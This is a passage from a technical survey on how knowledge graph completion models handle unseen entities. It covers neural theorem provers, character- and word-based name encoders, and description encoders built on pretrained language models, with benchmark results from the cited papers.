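The query scores 0.905. The prover also tries less sensible routes, such as matching the goal (Abe, fatherOf, Z) with the fact about Homer and Bart, but the similarity between Abe and Homer limits their scores to 0.449.

### Learning the rules

A person can write the rules by hand, but the prover can also learn them. The user supplies a template such as

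(X, s, Z) and (Z, t, Y) imply (X, r, Y)

in which r, s and t are vectors with random starting values. Training adjusts them together with all the other vectors, raising the scores of known facts and lowering those of corrupted ones. Since every known fact would be a perfect proof of itself, the procedure hides each fact while the prover tries to derive it from the others.

To read a learned rule, one replaces each of its vectors with the most similar known relation. The rule's confidence is the lowest of these similarities, and no proof that uses the rule can score higher. On a small graph of countries and regions, the prover learned with a confidence of 0.90 that locatedIn is transitive (a place inside a subregion is also inside the larger region). A rule that locates a country from its neighbours' neighbours had a confidence of only 0.32.

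### An unseen entity in a proof

Suppose someone adds a new family after training, with the facts (Omar, fatherOf, Lena) and (Lena, parentOf, Sami). All three are unseen entities, so their rows hold random numbers. DistMult's score for (Omar, grandpaOf, Sami) would be as meaningless as the −0.35 for Greece.

The prover's score is 0.905, the same as for Abe and Bart. The prover binds X to Omar and Y to Sami without lowering the score. It then matches the goal (Omar, fatherOf, Z) with the fact (Omar, fatherOf, Lena), and the distance between Omar's vector and itself is zero, whatever its values. The same is true of Lena and Sami in the second goal. The only imperfect match in the proof is between two relations, both of which were in the training data.

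This conclusion comes from the definition of the score, not from an experiment. If it is right, an entity's row in the table serves only as a label, and a learned rule works on a new entity without retraining, provided that the prover can search the facts about that entity.

However, the prover also compares different entities, and a random vector may be close to another by chance. In an example from *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), one attempt to prove that Bob is An's child uses the fact that An is Bob's mother and treats "mother" as similar to "child" and An as similar to Bob.

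How much harm this does depends on the size of the random numbers. Rocktäschel and Riedel draw their starting values by Xavier initialisation, which gives smaller numbers for larger tables. The countries graph has 272 entities and two relations. With 50 numbers per vector, two random rows would be about 0.79 apart, a similarity of about 0.46. Suppose two new countries are added, and the only fact about the first one's location is that it is in Europe. The prover can match (second country, locatedIn, Europe) directly with that fact and score about 0.46. If the second country is in Asia, and the only proof of this goes through the neighbours' neighbours, the correct answer can score at most 0.32, so the false one ranks higher.

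Filling the rows with standard normal numbers seems to be a simple remedy. Two random rows of length 50 are then about 10 apart and their similarity is below 0.0001, so false proofs of this kind disappear. A program could also require new entities to match exactly, as Prolog does.

A new entity would still lack proofs that depend on its vector having been trained. In a later version of the prover, one proof that Congo is part of Africa starts from the fact that Congo is an instance of "African country", and works because the vectors for "Africa" and "African country" are similar. It scores 0.787. Another proof reverses the known fact that Africa has Congo as a part, and scores 0.995. If "Africa" had a random vector, only the second proof would still work.

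### Results on small graphs

Rocktäschel and Riedel compared their prover with ComplEx on four small graphs. Countries, the graph described above, has 1,158 facts. Kinship covers family terms among the Alyawarra people of Australia, Nations covers relations between states, and UMLS covers medical concepts. Rocktäschel and Riedel tested the prover by itself and a joint version, in which ComplEx helps train the prover's vectors but only the prover makes predictions. The table gives MRRs for the three graphs on which they used this metric.

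| Graph | ComplEx | Prover | Joint version | Prover, corrected in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Nations | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| UMLS | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

On Countries, Rocktäschel and Riedel measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 is perfect. On the easiest of three tasks, the prover alone scored 90.8 and ComplEx scored 99.4. On the hardest, which requires the neighbours' neighbours, the prover alone scored 56.7 and ComplEx scored 48.4. Rocktäschel and Riedel concluded that the joint version outperforms ComplEx on three of the four graphs, although by MRR it leads on only one of the three in the table.

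The last column weakens this conclusion. *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language* (Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues, 2020), which Rocktäschel and Riedel also co-wrote, reports that the 2017 evaluation code was faulty and inflated the results. It gives corrected figures only for the prover. ComplEx's scores may have been inflated too, so the size of the true gap is unclear.

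These tests are also transductive. The test countries, for instance, lose some or all of the facts about their location but remain in the training graph as neighbours of other countries. Their vectors are trained, so the results don't show whether the prover works on unseen entities.

### Does the prover learn the rules at all?

A prover can apply a rule to a new entity only if it has learned the rule, and high scores on test facts don't show that it has. The true rules behind a real graph are usually unknown, so de Jong and Sha (2019) made artificial data with known rules for *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration*. Each dataset has five relations or properties, which are true or false at random except that one rule holds among them. For example, whenever P1 and P2 are true of an entity, P0 is too. They gave the prover three trainable copies of the correct rule template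 and repeated each experiment 50 times.

The table shows how often the prover recovered the planted rule. It also shows the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a true fact scores higher than a false one (0.5 for guessing). The last two columns are for a modified training procedure explained below.

| Conditions in the planted rule | Rule recovered | ROC-AUC | Rule recovered, modified | ROC-AUC, modified |
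|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 48% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.95 |
| two | 4% | 0.81 | 92% | 0.96 |
| three | 2% | 0.81 | 38% | 0.93 |

The original prover almost never found a rule with two conditions, yet it still predicted facts much better than chance. De Jong and Sha's explanation is that it usually learns a shortcut. Suppose the planted rule is that anyone with a brother has a sibling. The prover can learn this rule, or it can move the vectors for hasBrother and hasSibling together and match one fact directly with the other. Training improves only the highest-scoring proof of each fact, so if the shortcut scores higher at the start, each step raises its score further and the rule's vectors never change.

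Two further results support this explanation. At the end of training, the scores of the best rule and the shortcut had a correlation of −0.85, so one tended to succeed at the expense of the other. When De Jong and Sha halved the distance between one rule's starting vectors and the correct ones, recovery of two-condition rules rose from 0 to 90 percent, so the template could express the rule but training had failed to find it. The modified procedure updates the two best proofs of each type, so that a rule that starts badly still improves. When it updated the three best proofs of each type instead, it recovered 64 percent of the three-condition rules.

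On this evidence, the original prover usually learned to reason by similarity, though it is able to learn other ways of reasoning. But the similarity is between relations. The shortcut matches (Emily, hasSibling) with (Emily, hasBrother), and Emily matches herself perfectly, so it should work equally well if Emily is new. The shortcut is still worse than a rule, which works in one direction only. Distance is symmetric, so a prover that infers siblings from brothers in this way also infers brothers from siblings, and will wrongly give a brother to someone who only has sisters.

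The shortcut also can't represent a rule with two conditions. If P0 requires both P1 and P2, placing P0 near P1 predicts P0 for every entity with P1, including those without P2. That would explain why the prover's scores were decent on average but poor at the top of the ranking. Its MRR was 0.04 before the change and 0.27 after.

### Larger graphs

In Prolog, most proof attempts stop at the first mismatch. With soft unification, nearly everything matches a little, so the prover has to follow nearly every path. For a rule with two conditions and a graph of 1,000 facts, Rocktäschel and Riedel count a million proof scores for a single query, and only the best one affects training.

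Minervini, Bosnjak and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Neural Theorem Proving at Scale*, reduced this computation by comparing each goal only with the facts whose vectors are nearest to its own. This made it possible to train the prover on WordNet11, the dataset that Hamaguchi and colleagues used for their unseen entities. The prover judged 65.7 percent of the test triples correctly, well below the 87.8 percent of Hamaguchi and colleagues' network on the same full dataset, although the prover's settings had not been fully tuned.

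The 2020 version, the Greedy Neural Theorem Prover, also restricts the search to the rules whose conclusions are closest to the goal. Its results on FB122, a set of 91,638 Freebase triples, are the most informative because the test triples come in two groups. One group consists of 6,186 triples that follow from known rules, such as "spouse" being symmetric. The other has 5,057 triples that do not. These are the MRRs:

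| Model | Triples that follow from rules | Other triples |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.630 | 0.296 |
| DistMult | 0.874 | 0.313 |
| ComplEx | 0.887 | 0.329 |
| Greedy prover | 0.977 | 0.313 |

The prover had to learn the rules from the training facts. It clearly outperforms the link predictors when rules determine the answer and does about as well as they do otherwise. This matches the distinction between entailed facts and likely ones, and suggests that at least the simpler rules can be learned from real data. On WN18RR the prover's MRR was 0.434, slightly below ComplEx's 0.440. Nearly all the entities in these tests also appeared in the training graphs.

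*Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Conditional Theorem Prover, which generates rules instead of searching a list of them. A small network takes the vector of the goal's relation and produces the vectors of a suitable rule. Given grandfatherOf, it might output vectors close to fatherOf and parentOf, which become the rule's two conditions. On the Nations dataset, two such networks were enough, while the original prover tried sixty rules for each goal. The new prover's MRR there was 0.709, compared with 0.658 for the better of two greedy versions.

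Each network can produce only one rule per relation, but a relation may need several. Someone's sister can be their father's daughter or their sister's sister, for example, which takes two rules. Morris, Minervini and Blunsom (2022), in *Learning Proof Path Selection Policies in Neural Theorem Proving*, point out that a prover therefore needs as many networks as there are rules with the same conclusion. With n networks, m conditions per rule and proofs of depth d, the computation grows as (n × m)^d. With two conditions and a depth of five, this is 100,000 for five networks and over a million for eight. Morris and colleagues therefore train another network to choose the few most promising rules at each step.

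### New families and longer chains

The best evidence on new entities comes from *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of short generated stories about invented families. The model has to work out how two of the characters are related. In one story, Brett is Frank's father, Boyd is Frank's brother and Jim is Boyd's son, so Brett is Jim's grandfather. The task gets harder as the chain of facts gets longer, and this chain has three. Models typically train on chains of two to four facts and are tested on chains of up to ten.

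Every story has a new family, with names drawn at random from a list of 300. A model may have seen the name Frank before, but that Frank had different relatives, so nothing it learned about him helps. Sinha and colleagues went further in their own experiments and replaced each name with a placeholder whose vector is random and fixed during training.

Their results suggest that new families alone do not cause the difficulty. A graph attention network that received each family as a graph answered every question correctly when it was trained and tested on chains of two and three facts, although the test families were new and the vectors random. Like every other model tested, it became steadily less accurate as the chains got longer.

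The conditional prover coped much better with length. It also receives the family as a graph. Morris and colleagues trained it on chains of two to four facts and measured its average accuracy in percent:

| Rule-producing networks | Chains of 4 facts | Chains of 10 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| 8 | 79.9 | 77.9 |

The first column of results is for new families, with chains of lengths seen in training. The second is also for new families, but the chains are more than twice as long as any in training, and accuracy hardly changes. A prover can handle a longer chain by applying the same rules more times, if it is allowed to search deeply enough. In a separate experiment, accuracy on chains of ten was 16 percent with a search depth of one, 46 percent with a depth of three and 76 percent with a depth of five.

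It's hard to see how a prover could do this by entity similarity, since the vector for "Frank" contains no information about the Frank in the story. It must be applying something like rules, and the rules Minervini and colleagues extracted from their trained model look right, for example that a child of a child is a grandchild. But explicit rules may not be necessary. The researchers also gave the facts, one after another, to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input as a sequence. It was surprisingly accurate, and on chains of nine facts the gap between it and the prover was less statistically significant than the gaps for the other baselines.

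CLUTRR is a weaker test of new entities than it appears, because the names come from a fixed list and a new person may have a symbol already seen in training. Each family is also a separate small graph, so a random vector has few other entities to resemble by chance. Adding an untrained entity to a graph with thousands of trained ones would be a harder test, but none of the provers' link prediction experiments was designed to do this.

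These provers can't read CLUTRR's stories, so someone has to supply the relations as labelled links. *PBEBench* (2025) gave the stories to language models as text, with a fixed prompt and no training on the task. Models that reason at length before answering did slightly better than those that don't.

The provers also depend on the relations they were trained on. A rule is a set of relation vectors, so if a new graph uses an untrained relation such as "ancestorOf", whose vector is random, learned rules will match it only by chance.

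## Can an entity's name be read letter by letter or word by word instead?

An entity added to a graph may have no facts, but it nearly always has a name. A name encoder is a network that computes the entity's vector from that name. It stores vectors for words or letters, so the entity doesn't need a row of its own. Training adjusts these vectors on the same task as the rest of the model, so the entity vectors computed from them should contain information that helps with that task.

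### Averaging the words

Socher, Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning With Neural Tensor Networks for Knowledge Base Completion*, proposed a simple version in 2013. Their table has one row per word instead of one per entity, and an entity's vector is the average of its words' vectors:

v(homo sapiens) = 0.5 × (v(homo) + v(sapiens))

Every training fact about *homo sapiens* also updates the vector for "homo", which *homo erectus* shares. If the graph records that *homo sapiens* is a type of hominid, the model can predict that *homo erectus* is one too, even if the vector for "erectus" has barely changed from its random starting values.

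The model judged whether triples were true or false, and half of them were false. When its word vectors started from values learned on a large text collection, it was right on 86.2 percent of WordNet triples and 90.0 percent of Freebase triples about people. With random starting values, the figures were 84.7 and 88.9 percent, so most of the accuracy came from the graph.

In one of Socher and colleagues' examples, the training facts give the historian Francesco Guicciardini's profession and his birthplace, Florence, and the model correctly infers that he was male and Italian, partly because the graph contains other people called Francesco. But the test is unusually well suited to using names, because they left out relations such as spouse and place of birth, which they considered too hard to predict. Of the relations they kept, gender was the easiest (96.6 percent) and the institution a person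 belonged to was the hardest (77.2 percent).

*Learning New Facts From Knowledge Bases With Neural Tensor Networks* (Chen, Socher and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper on the same model, points out that word vectors also make it possible to ask about entities that WordNet doesn't contain. However, its accuracy figures are for test triples from WordNet.

Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Multi-Relational Semantics Using Neural-Embedding Models*, found that predictions got worse when they represented each entity by the average of the vectors for the words in its name. On a Freebase subset with 14,541 entities, a variant of DistMult had an MRR of 0.39 with one vector per entity and 0.28 with averaged word vectors. Yang, Yih and colleagues suspect this is because the words in the names of people, places, organisations and films often have little to do with what the names refer to.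 These types make up more than 73 percent of the entities.

The two results may be compatible because the tests differ. Socher and colleagues tested properties such as gender, for which a first name is good evidence. Yang and colleagues asked the model to rank every entity in the graph for 401 relations, and a first name is little help in predicting which film somebody directed.

### Reading the letters

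Averaging moves the problem from entities to words, since a word that is missing from the table still has no vector. Ling, Luís and colleagues (2015), in *Finding Function in Form*, give the example of "Frenchification", which a word table can't represent even if "French" and the ending "-ification" are both familiar. Their model therefore stores vectors only for characters and computes a word's vector in four steps:

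1. It looks up the vector of each character in the word.
2. An LSTM reads the characters from left to right. After each one it updates its state, a list of numbers that depends on the current character and the previous state.
3. A second LSTM does the same from right to left.
4. The model combines the two final states, s_f and s_b, into the word's vector.

The last step is

v(word) = D_f · s_f + D_b · s_b + b

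where the matrices D_f and D_b and the vector b are learned. Reading in sequence matters because a plain sum of character vectors would be the same for "dog" and "god".

Ling and colleagues tested the model on predicting the next word in Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In English, the letter model had a perplexity of 57.4, compared with 59.4 for a word table. In Turkish, which has very many word forms because it builds words by adding suffixes, the letter model had 32.9, compared with 44.0 for the table. The letter model was also much smaller, with about 180,000 parameters in English compared with the table's 4.3 million.

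They also gave the model invented words. The known words closest to "Noahshire" were Nottinghamshire, Bucharest, Saxony, Johannesburg and Gloucestershire, all places. The closest to "phding" were "mixing", "modelling" and other words ending in "-ing". This is how a model should treat a new entity, at least with respect to its type.

Spelling can also be a poor guide to meaning. "Butter" and "batter" differ by one letter, while "rich" and "affluent" mean the same and look nothing alike. A large enough network can learn such exceptions for words in its training data, but a new word's spelling doesn't show whether it is an exception.

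The model can read any word, but its output layer covers only the 5,000 most frequent words, with a single "unknown" symbol for the rest. Copying words from the input is a separate remedy for this. A link predictor avoids the problem because its possible answers are entities with names, and the encoder can compute a vector for each of them.

### Pieces of words

Subword units lie between letters and words. The program fastText, for instance, represents a word by averaging the vectors of the short letter sequences in it, such as "Tok", "oky" and "kyo" for "Tokyo". A new word usually shares some of these sequences with known words.

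*Multi-level Representations for Fine-Grained Typing of Knowledge Base Entities* (Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze, 2017) measured how much a name reveals about an entity's type. Classifiers were trained to label Freebase entities with any of 102 types, such as hospital or food. About 15,000 of the 60,000 test entities had names that shared no words with the names in the training data. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of assigned types that are correct with the share of correct types that the classifier finds (1 is perfect).

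| What the classifier knows about the name | Some words seen in training names | No words seen in training names |
|---|---|---|
| Which words it contains | 0.435 | 0.065 |
| Its letters | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| fastText subword vectors | 0.612 | 0.499 |
| Letters and subword vectors | 0.616 | 0.508 |

A classifier that uses only which words occur in a name is nearly useless for names made of new words. The other three lose some accuracy but still work. The comparison between letters and subwords isn't quite fair, because the fastText vectors were trained on about four billion words of web text and the letter network only on the training names.

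Names were still much less informative than the sentences in which an entity occurs. Vectors learned from those sentences gave an F1 of 0.796 on all test entities, while the best classifier that used only names gave 0.603. But for entities mentioned fewer than five times, as new entities are likely to be, adding the name to the sentence-based vector raised F1 from 0.677 to 0.760.

### Computing a missing word's vector

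A dictionary can help where spelling does not. Bahdanau, Bosc and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Compute Word Embeddings On the Fly*, point out that nothing in the spelling of "The Beatles" indicates that they are a rock band. When their model meets a rare word, it fetches the word's definition from WordNet and computes a vector from it, either by averaging the vectors of the words in the definition or by reading them with an LSTM. If the word also has a row of its own, the model adds the two:

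v(word) = row(word) + W · v(definition)

W is a learned matrix. The part of the network that reads definitions is trained with the rest of the model, so it can learn which parts of a definition are useful for the task. The same method can handle spelling by treating a word's letters as its definition, so that "Word" is defined as "W", "o", "r", "d".

They tried this on two tasks, among others. One was to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph, and the other was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both results are percentages of correct answers:

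| How the model represents rare words | Finding answers | Comparing sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One vector shared by all of them | 52.6 | 82.8 |
| Spelling | 61.9 | 82.9 |
| Definition | 58.9 | 84.4 |
| Spelling and definition | 63.1 | not tested |
| Vectors pretrained on 840 billion words | 64.2 | 86.4 |

Spelling helped a lot with finding answers but hardly at all with comparing sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that definitions did worse than spelling at finding answers because the dictionary lacks many words. Another reason is probably that it often helps to recognise that a rare word in the question also appears in the paragraph, and spelling is enough for that. Comparing sentences takes some knowledge of what the words mean, for example to judge whether "actress" is compatible with "woman".

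Definitions don't always help. The dictionary describes an arrow as a projectile, but "projectile" was too rare to have a useful vector, so the model couldn't connect "arrow" with "weapon". It also had no entry for "Mark Twain", since the method looks up single words. When a definition exists, it seems to be better evidence than spelling. Ruzzetti, Ranaldi and colleagues (2021) found in *Lacking the embedding of a word?* that vectors computed from definitions were significantly better for rare words than fastText's. Most entities in a knowledge graph are not in a dictionary, but many have a short description that a language model pretrained on large text collections can use.

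### Recognising an entity in a question

Golub and He (2016), in *Character-Level Question Answering with Attention*, applied letter encoders to a knowledge graph. To answer a question such as "Where was Barack Obama born?", their system finds the entity (Barack Obama) and the relation (place of birth), then looks up the answer in Freebase. It first collects candidate entities whose English names occur in the question, at most ten per name. An LSTM reads the question letter by letter, and two other networks read the names of the candidate entities and relations. The system then chooses the entity and relation whose vectors are closest to those it computes from the question.

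Only 24 percent of the distinct words in the names of Golub and He's test entities occur in the training data, so the questions do test unseen entities. The letter-based system got both the entity and the relation right for 70.9 percent of the questions. A version that read whole words got 53.9 percent, with about sixteen times as many parameters. The best earlier system in the same setting reached 62.7 percent after training on 26 million examples, while Golub and He used about 76,000.

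A second experiment showed that the difference came mostly from identifying entities. The system had to pick the correct entity and relation from a set that also contained 200 random entities and 200 random relations. The letter version chose the right entity 96.6 percent of the time and the word version 45.5 percent. For relations they were almost equal, at 80.0 and 78.8 percent, because 886 of the 1,034 relations in the test questions also occurred in training.

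The letter encoder therefore handles new names, but the task requires less of it than link prediction does. The question contains the entity's name, so the system only has to match two nearly identical strings. It can find "phrenology" in a question without any information about what phrenology is. In the link prediction query (Maria, hasNationality, ?), the correct answer is "Greece", whose spelling is unrelated to "Maria", so the vectors have to contain some information about the two entities.

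### Moving name encoders between graphs

*Knowledge Base Completion Meets Transfer Learning* (Kocijan and Lukasiewicz, 2021) tested name encoders on link prediction. A GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, reads each entity's name word by word, starting from pretrained word vectors. A second GRU reads the names of relations, so new relations get vectors too. The encoders' output goes to one of three scoring functions, TuckER, ConvE or 5⋆E.

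They first trained everything on OlpBench, a set of 30 million facts from the text of English Wikipedia, and then continued training on a smaller graph. The transfer doesn't require anyone to match up the entities of the two graphs. For comparison, they ran the same scoring functions with an ordinary table of entity vectors, which started either from random numbers or from the vectors that the pretrained encoder computes for the names. These are the MRRs on ReVerb20K, a graph of facts that a program extracted from text:

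| Scoring function | Table, random start | Table, start from pretrained encoder | Name encoder, not pretrained | Name encoder, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.196 | 0.379 | 0.364 | 0.397 |
| ConvE | 0.282 | 0.400 | 0.387 | 0.409 |
| 5⋆E | 0.228 | 0.249 | 0.390 | 0.417 |

Most of the gain comes from using names at all. With TuckER, a name encoder without pretraining raised the MRR from 0.196 to 0.364, and pretraining added another 0.033. Matching entities to an existing table of vectors helped much less. When Kocijan and Lukasiewicz started TuckER from vectors trained on all of Wikidata, for the entities they could find there, the MRR was 0.215. A model of the same size that started from the name encoder's vectors got 0.369.

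The benefit almost disappears on the standard benchmarks. Pretraining raised the MRR by 0.004 or 0.005 on FB15k-237 and by at most 0.006 on WN18RR. WN18RR is about words and grammar-like relations, so Wikipedia facts may not help much there. The other likely reason is the amount of data. ReVerb20K has 15,500 training triples for 11,100 entities, while FB15k-237 has 272,000 for 14,500. An entity therefore occurs in about three training triples on average in ReVerb20K and nearly forty in FB15k-237. Names help most when an entity's row in the embedding table gets few updates, and a new entity's row gets none.

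These results all come after further training on the target graph. Kocijan and Lukasiewicz also tested name encoders zero-shot, without any training on the target graph. At least 99 percent of the test triples in ReVerb20K and a larger graph, ReVerb45K, contain an entity or relation that doesn't occur in OlpBench. The best zero-shot MRR was 0.012 on ReVerb20K and 0.019 on ReVerb45K, compared with 0.001 for an untrained model.

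The average rank of the correct answer is slightly more encouraging. With TuckER on ReVerb20K it improved from 4,862 to 1,486, so the encoder moves the correct answer towards the top, but rarely close to first place. Kocijan and Lukasiewicz call this "approximate knowledge". Part of the weakness comes from the pretrained model, whose MRR was only about 0.05 even on OlpBench's own test facts, though it had to rank 2.4 million entities there.

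### When a name helps and when it misleads

Names are useful when people choose them by a rule. Anything called "University of …" is almost certainly a university. A family name such as Papadopoulos suggests Greek nationality, and many medicines end in "-en", like Lipofen and acetaminophen. Such names usually reveal only the entity's type. Lipofen lowers blood fats and acetaminophen relieves pain, so the shared ending doesn't show which illness either drug treats. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze similarly note that a person's name doesn't indicate whether they are a politician or an athlete.

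Suppose a DistMult model represents each entity by averaging two-dimensional vectors for the words in its name. Training has produced (3, 0) for "university", (0, 0) for "of" and (0, 3) for "Georgia", while "Patras" is a new word with the random vector (−0.1, 0.3). Two new entities, the University of Patras and the University of Georgia, then have the vectors (0.97, 0.1), after rounding, and (1, 1).

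Let the relation instanceOf have the vector (1, 0). With "university" as the tail, the two entities score

0.97 × 1 × 3 ≈ 2.9 and 1 × 1 × 3 = 3.0

so the model recognises both as universities, although it has no trained vector for "Patras". Now let locatedIn have the vector (0, 1). The University of Georgia scores 1 × 1 × 3 = 3.0 with Georgia as the tail, which looks like a success. But there are two Georgias, a country in the Caucasus and an American state. They have the same name, hence the same vector and the same score, and the model can't tell which is correct. (It is the state.) For the University of Patras, the location depends entirely on the random numbers for "Patras". It scores 0.3 with Georgia, and if "Greece" has the vector (0, −2), it scores −0.2 with the correct country.

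The two Georgias would tie even without the averaging, because any encoder that reads only the name must give the same vector to two entities with the same name. More training can't separate them unless the graph uses longer labels, such as "Georgia (country)".

Single words can also mislead. Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze's word-based classifiers labeled the person Walter Leaf and the song title "Along Came A Spider" as living things because of the words "leaf" and "spider". The letter network got both right, apparently from the general shape of the names.

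Opaque identifiers are a worse case, because similar spelling doesn't indicate similar entities. Wikidata's identifier for Paris is Q90, and for Abraham Lincoln it is Q91. A letter encoder would receive nearly identical inputs for a city and a president. It could still memorise the difference during training, as a lookup table does, but it would learn nothing that applies to identifiers it was not trained on.

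### How partial is the remedy?

In *Neuro-Symbolic Deductive Reasoning for Cross-Knowledge Graph Entailment*, Ebrahimi, Sarker and colleagues (2021) restate the second premise of Ebrahimi and colleagues' earlier paper. They accept that character-level embeddings, subword units and vectors computed on the fly solve the problem of unseen words "in part", but consider them insufficient for transferring reasoning.

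If the only problem is that a new entity has no vector, reading its name letter by letter nearly solves it. A letter encoder returns a vector for any name in a familiar alphabet, and Golub and He's results show that these vectors are good enough to recognise names made of unfamiliar words.

Reading names partly works for link prediction. Names clearly improve predictions when the model can also train on the new graph, but without such training, Kocijan and Lukasiewicz's encoders very rarely rank the correct answer first. Those encoders are fairly small and read only names. A model with more knowledge of the world might get more out of the same name, but it would still have to guess about a person called Maria, because many people share that name.

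Computing entity vectors from names can cause errors in deduction. Suppose a neural theorem prover does this, and its graph contains (Atlanta, locatedIn, Georgia) and (Georgia, locatedIn, Caucasus). The first fact is about the state and the second is about the country, but the two Georgias have identical vectors, so they match with a similarity of 1. If the prover has learned that locatedIn is transitive, it concludes that Atlanta is in the Caucasus, and the match does not lower its confidence. Giving each Georgia its own random vector would prevent the mistake if the two vectors were far enough apart.

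## Does a description read by a pretrained language model solve the problem?

Many knowledge graphs store a short description of each entity, such as the opening of its Wikipedia article, and a network can compute the entity's vector from this text. Descriptions also help distinguish entities with the same name, such as Georgia the country and Georgia the state. The network is usually a pretrained language model, which has already learned to predict words in a very large collection of text. Pretraining helps it with descriptions it has never processed, but also makes the tests harder to interpret, because an entity that is new to the graph may occur many times in the pretraining text.

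### From a description to a vector

Daza, Cochez and Groth (2020), in *Inductive Entity Representations from Text via Link Prediction*, built a simple model of this kind, called BLP. It uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in hidden words in English Wikipedia and a collection of books. BERT consists of layers of attention over the whole text. BLP turns a description into a vector in four steps:

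1. It splits the description into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps the first 32 (64 on the largest graph).
2. It puts a special marker in front of the first token.
3. BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token and for the marker.
4. A learned matrix reduces the marker's vector to 128 numbers, which become the entity's vector.

The marker has no meaning of its own, so training can turn its vector into a summary of the whole text. The summary then goes into an ordinary scoring function. Daza and colleagues tried TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and SimplE, which is related to DistMult but splits each vector into two parts.

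Training also follows the usual recipe, with 64 corrupted triples for each true one. The losses tried include TransE's margin loss, with a margin of 1. With a lookup table, the gradient would change only a few rows, but in BLP it goes through the matrix into BERT's weights, which every description uses. A training step on a fact about Athens therefore also changes the vector BLP would give a city not yet in the graph.

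BERT has about 110 million parameters regardless of the graph's size, whereas a table of 128-dimensional vectors for 4.6 million entities would hold about 586 million numbers. Training takes more computation, though, because BERT has to process the entity descriptions for every training triple, and the work rises with the square of their length. After training, the entity vectors can all be computed once and stored, and a new entity needs only one pass through BERT. BLP still stores relation vectors in a table, so a new relation has no useful vector unless a language model reads its name as well.

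### Results on unseen entities

Daza and colleagues removed 10 percent of the entities in WN18RR and FB15k-237 for testing and another 10 percent for tuning, along with every triple that contains them. Each test triple has a new entity at one end or both, and the model ranks every entity in the graph, old and new. On Wikidata5M both ends are new and the model ranks only the 7,475 test entities, which is easier. The model gets no facts about a new entity in any of these tests.

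The descriptions are dictionary definitions in WN18RR and Wikipedia introductions in the other two graphs. The simplest baseline averages the vectors of the words in the description. DKRL, a model from 2016, reads them with a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words. These are the MRRs:

| Model | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | Wikidata5M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.362 |
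| DKRL | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.322 |
| KEPLER | not tested | not tested | 0.402 |
| BLP with TransE | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.478 |
| BLP with SimplE | 0.239 | 0.144 | 0.493 |

BLP with TransE does much better than plain averaging on WordNet but only slightly better on Freebase. Daza and colleagues suspect that small differences in syntax matter in dictionary definitions, while keywords are enough to identify most Freebase entities. Even the best model on Freebase ranks the correct answer first for only 11 percent of queries.

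KEPLER, a slightly earlier model, also encodes descriptions with a pretrained language model, but it keeps training the language model to fill in hidden words while learning to predict links. This extra training requires more computation and a large collection of long descriptions. All four versions of BLP did better than KEPLER without it.

With half as many training entities, BLP's MRR on FB15k-237 was about 27 percent lower, so the encoder needs many examples to learn what to extract from a text. BLP also does significantly worse than models with a lookup table when every test entity is in the training data. Daza and colleagues explain that BLP has to learn a complicated function from words to vectors, while a table can store whatever vector works best.

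### Pretraining on a large graph

*Pre-training Transformers for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) improved considerably on BLP with a model named iHT. Nine layers of the same type as BERT's encode the description. Three more compute a query vector from the head's and relation's vectors, instead of using the fixed formula of TransE or SimplE. A candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with the query vector. Training on Wikidata5M took about 60 hours on 16 GPUs.

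On the same 7,475 unseen entities, iHT reached an MRR of 0.634, against 0.493 for the best version of BLP. Nearly all of the gain is at the top of the ranking. The correct answer came first for 51.7 percent of queries with iHT and 28.9 percent with BLP, while Hits@10 was nearly the same (87.1 and 86.6 percent).

Chen and colleagues also changed one part of the model at a time. These MRRs are for a separate set of unseen entities, after shorter training:

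| Version of iHT | MRR |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.612 |
| Random starting weights instead of BERT's | 0.525 |
| 100 wrong answers per training example instead of 1,000 | 0.524 |
| Names instead of descriptions | 0.250 |

A description helps most when the entity is new. For new entities, giving the model only the name, without the description, lowered MRR by more than half, a much larger drop than removing BERT's pretraining caused. When the test entities were also in the training data, the same change lowered MRR only from 0.346 to 0.290, presumably because the model had already learned facts about each name.

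### When the text is only a phrase

Some graphs don't have descriptions of this length. In commonsense graphs, an entity is a phrase such as "pay for subway". *Inductive Learning on Commonsense Knowledge Graph Completion* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2020) studied two such graphs, ConceptNet and ATOMIC, whose entities average 2.9 and 4.4 words. New phrases appear constantly and have no links.

The InductivE model computes a vector for each phrase with BERT and fastText, then adds links to the new entity from the most similar phrases until it has five neighbours (three on ATOMIC). For example, "pay for subway" becomes a neighbour of "pay subway fare". Message passing then uses these links as if they were facts.

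For triples with at least one unseen entity, the MRR on ConceptNet was 0.182. ConvE and RotatE, which leave unseen entities with random vectors, scored 0.002 and 0.003. BERT's vectors alone scored 0.166 and fastText's 0.161, so a large language model has little advantage over fastText on three-word phrases.

The artificial links helped only when the program chose them well. Without them the MRR was 0.151, and it fell to 0.133 and 0.101 with two simpler rules that picked neighbours by comparing BERT's vectors directly. InductivE instead compares vectors that its own message passing has already refined.

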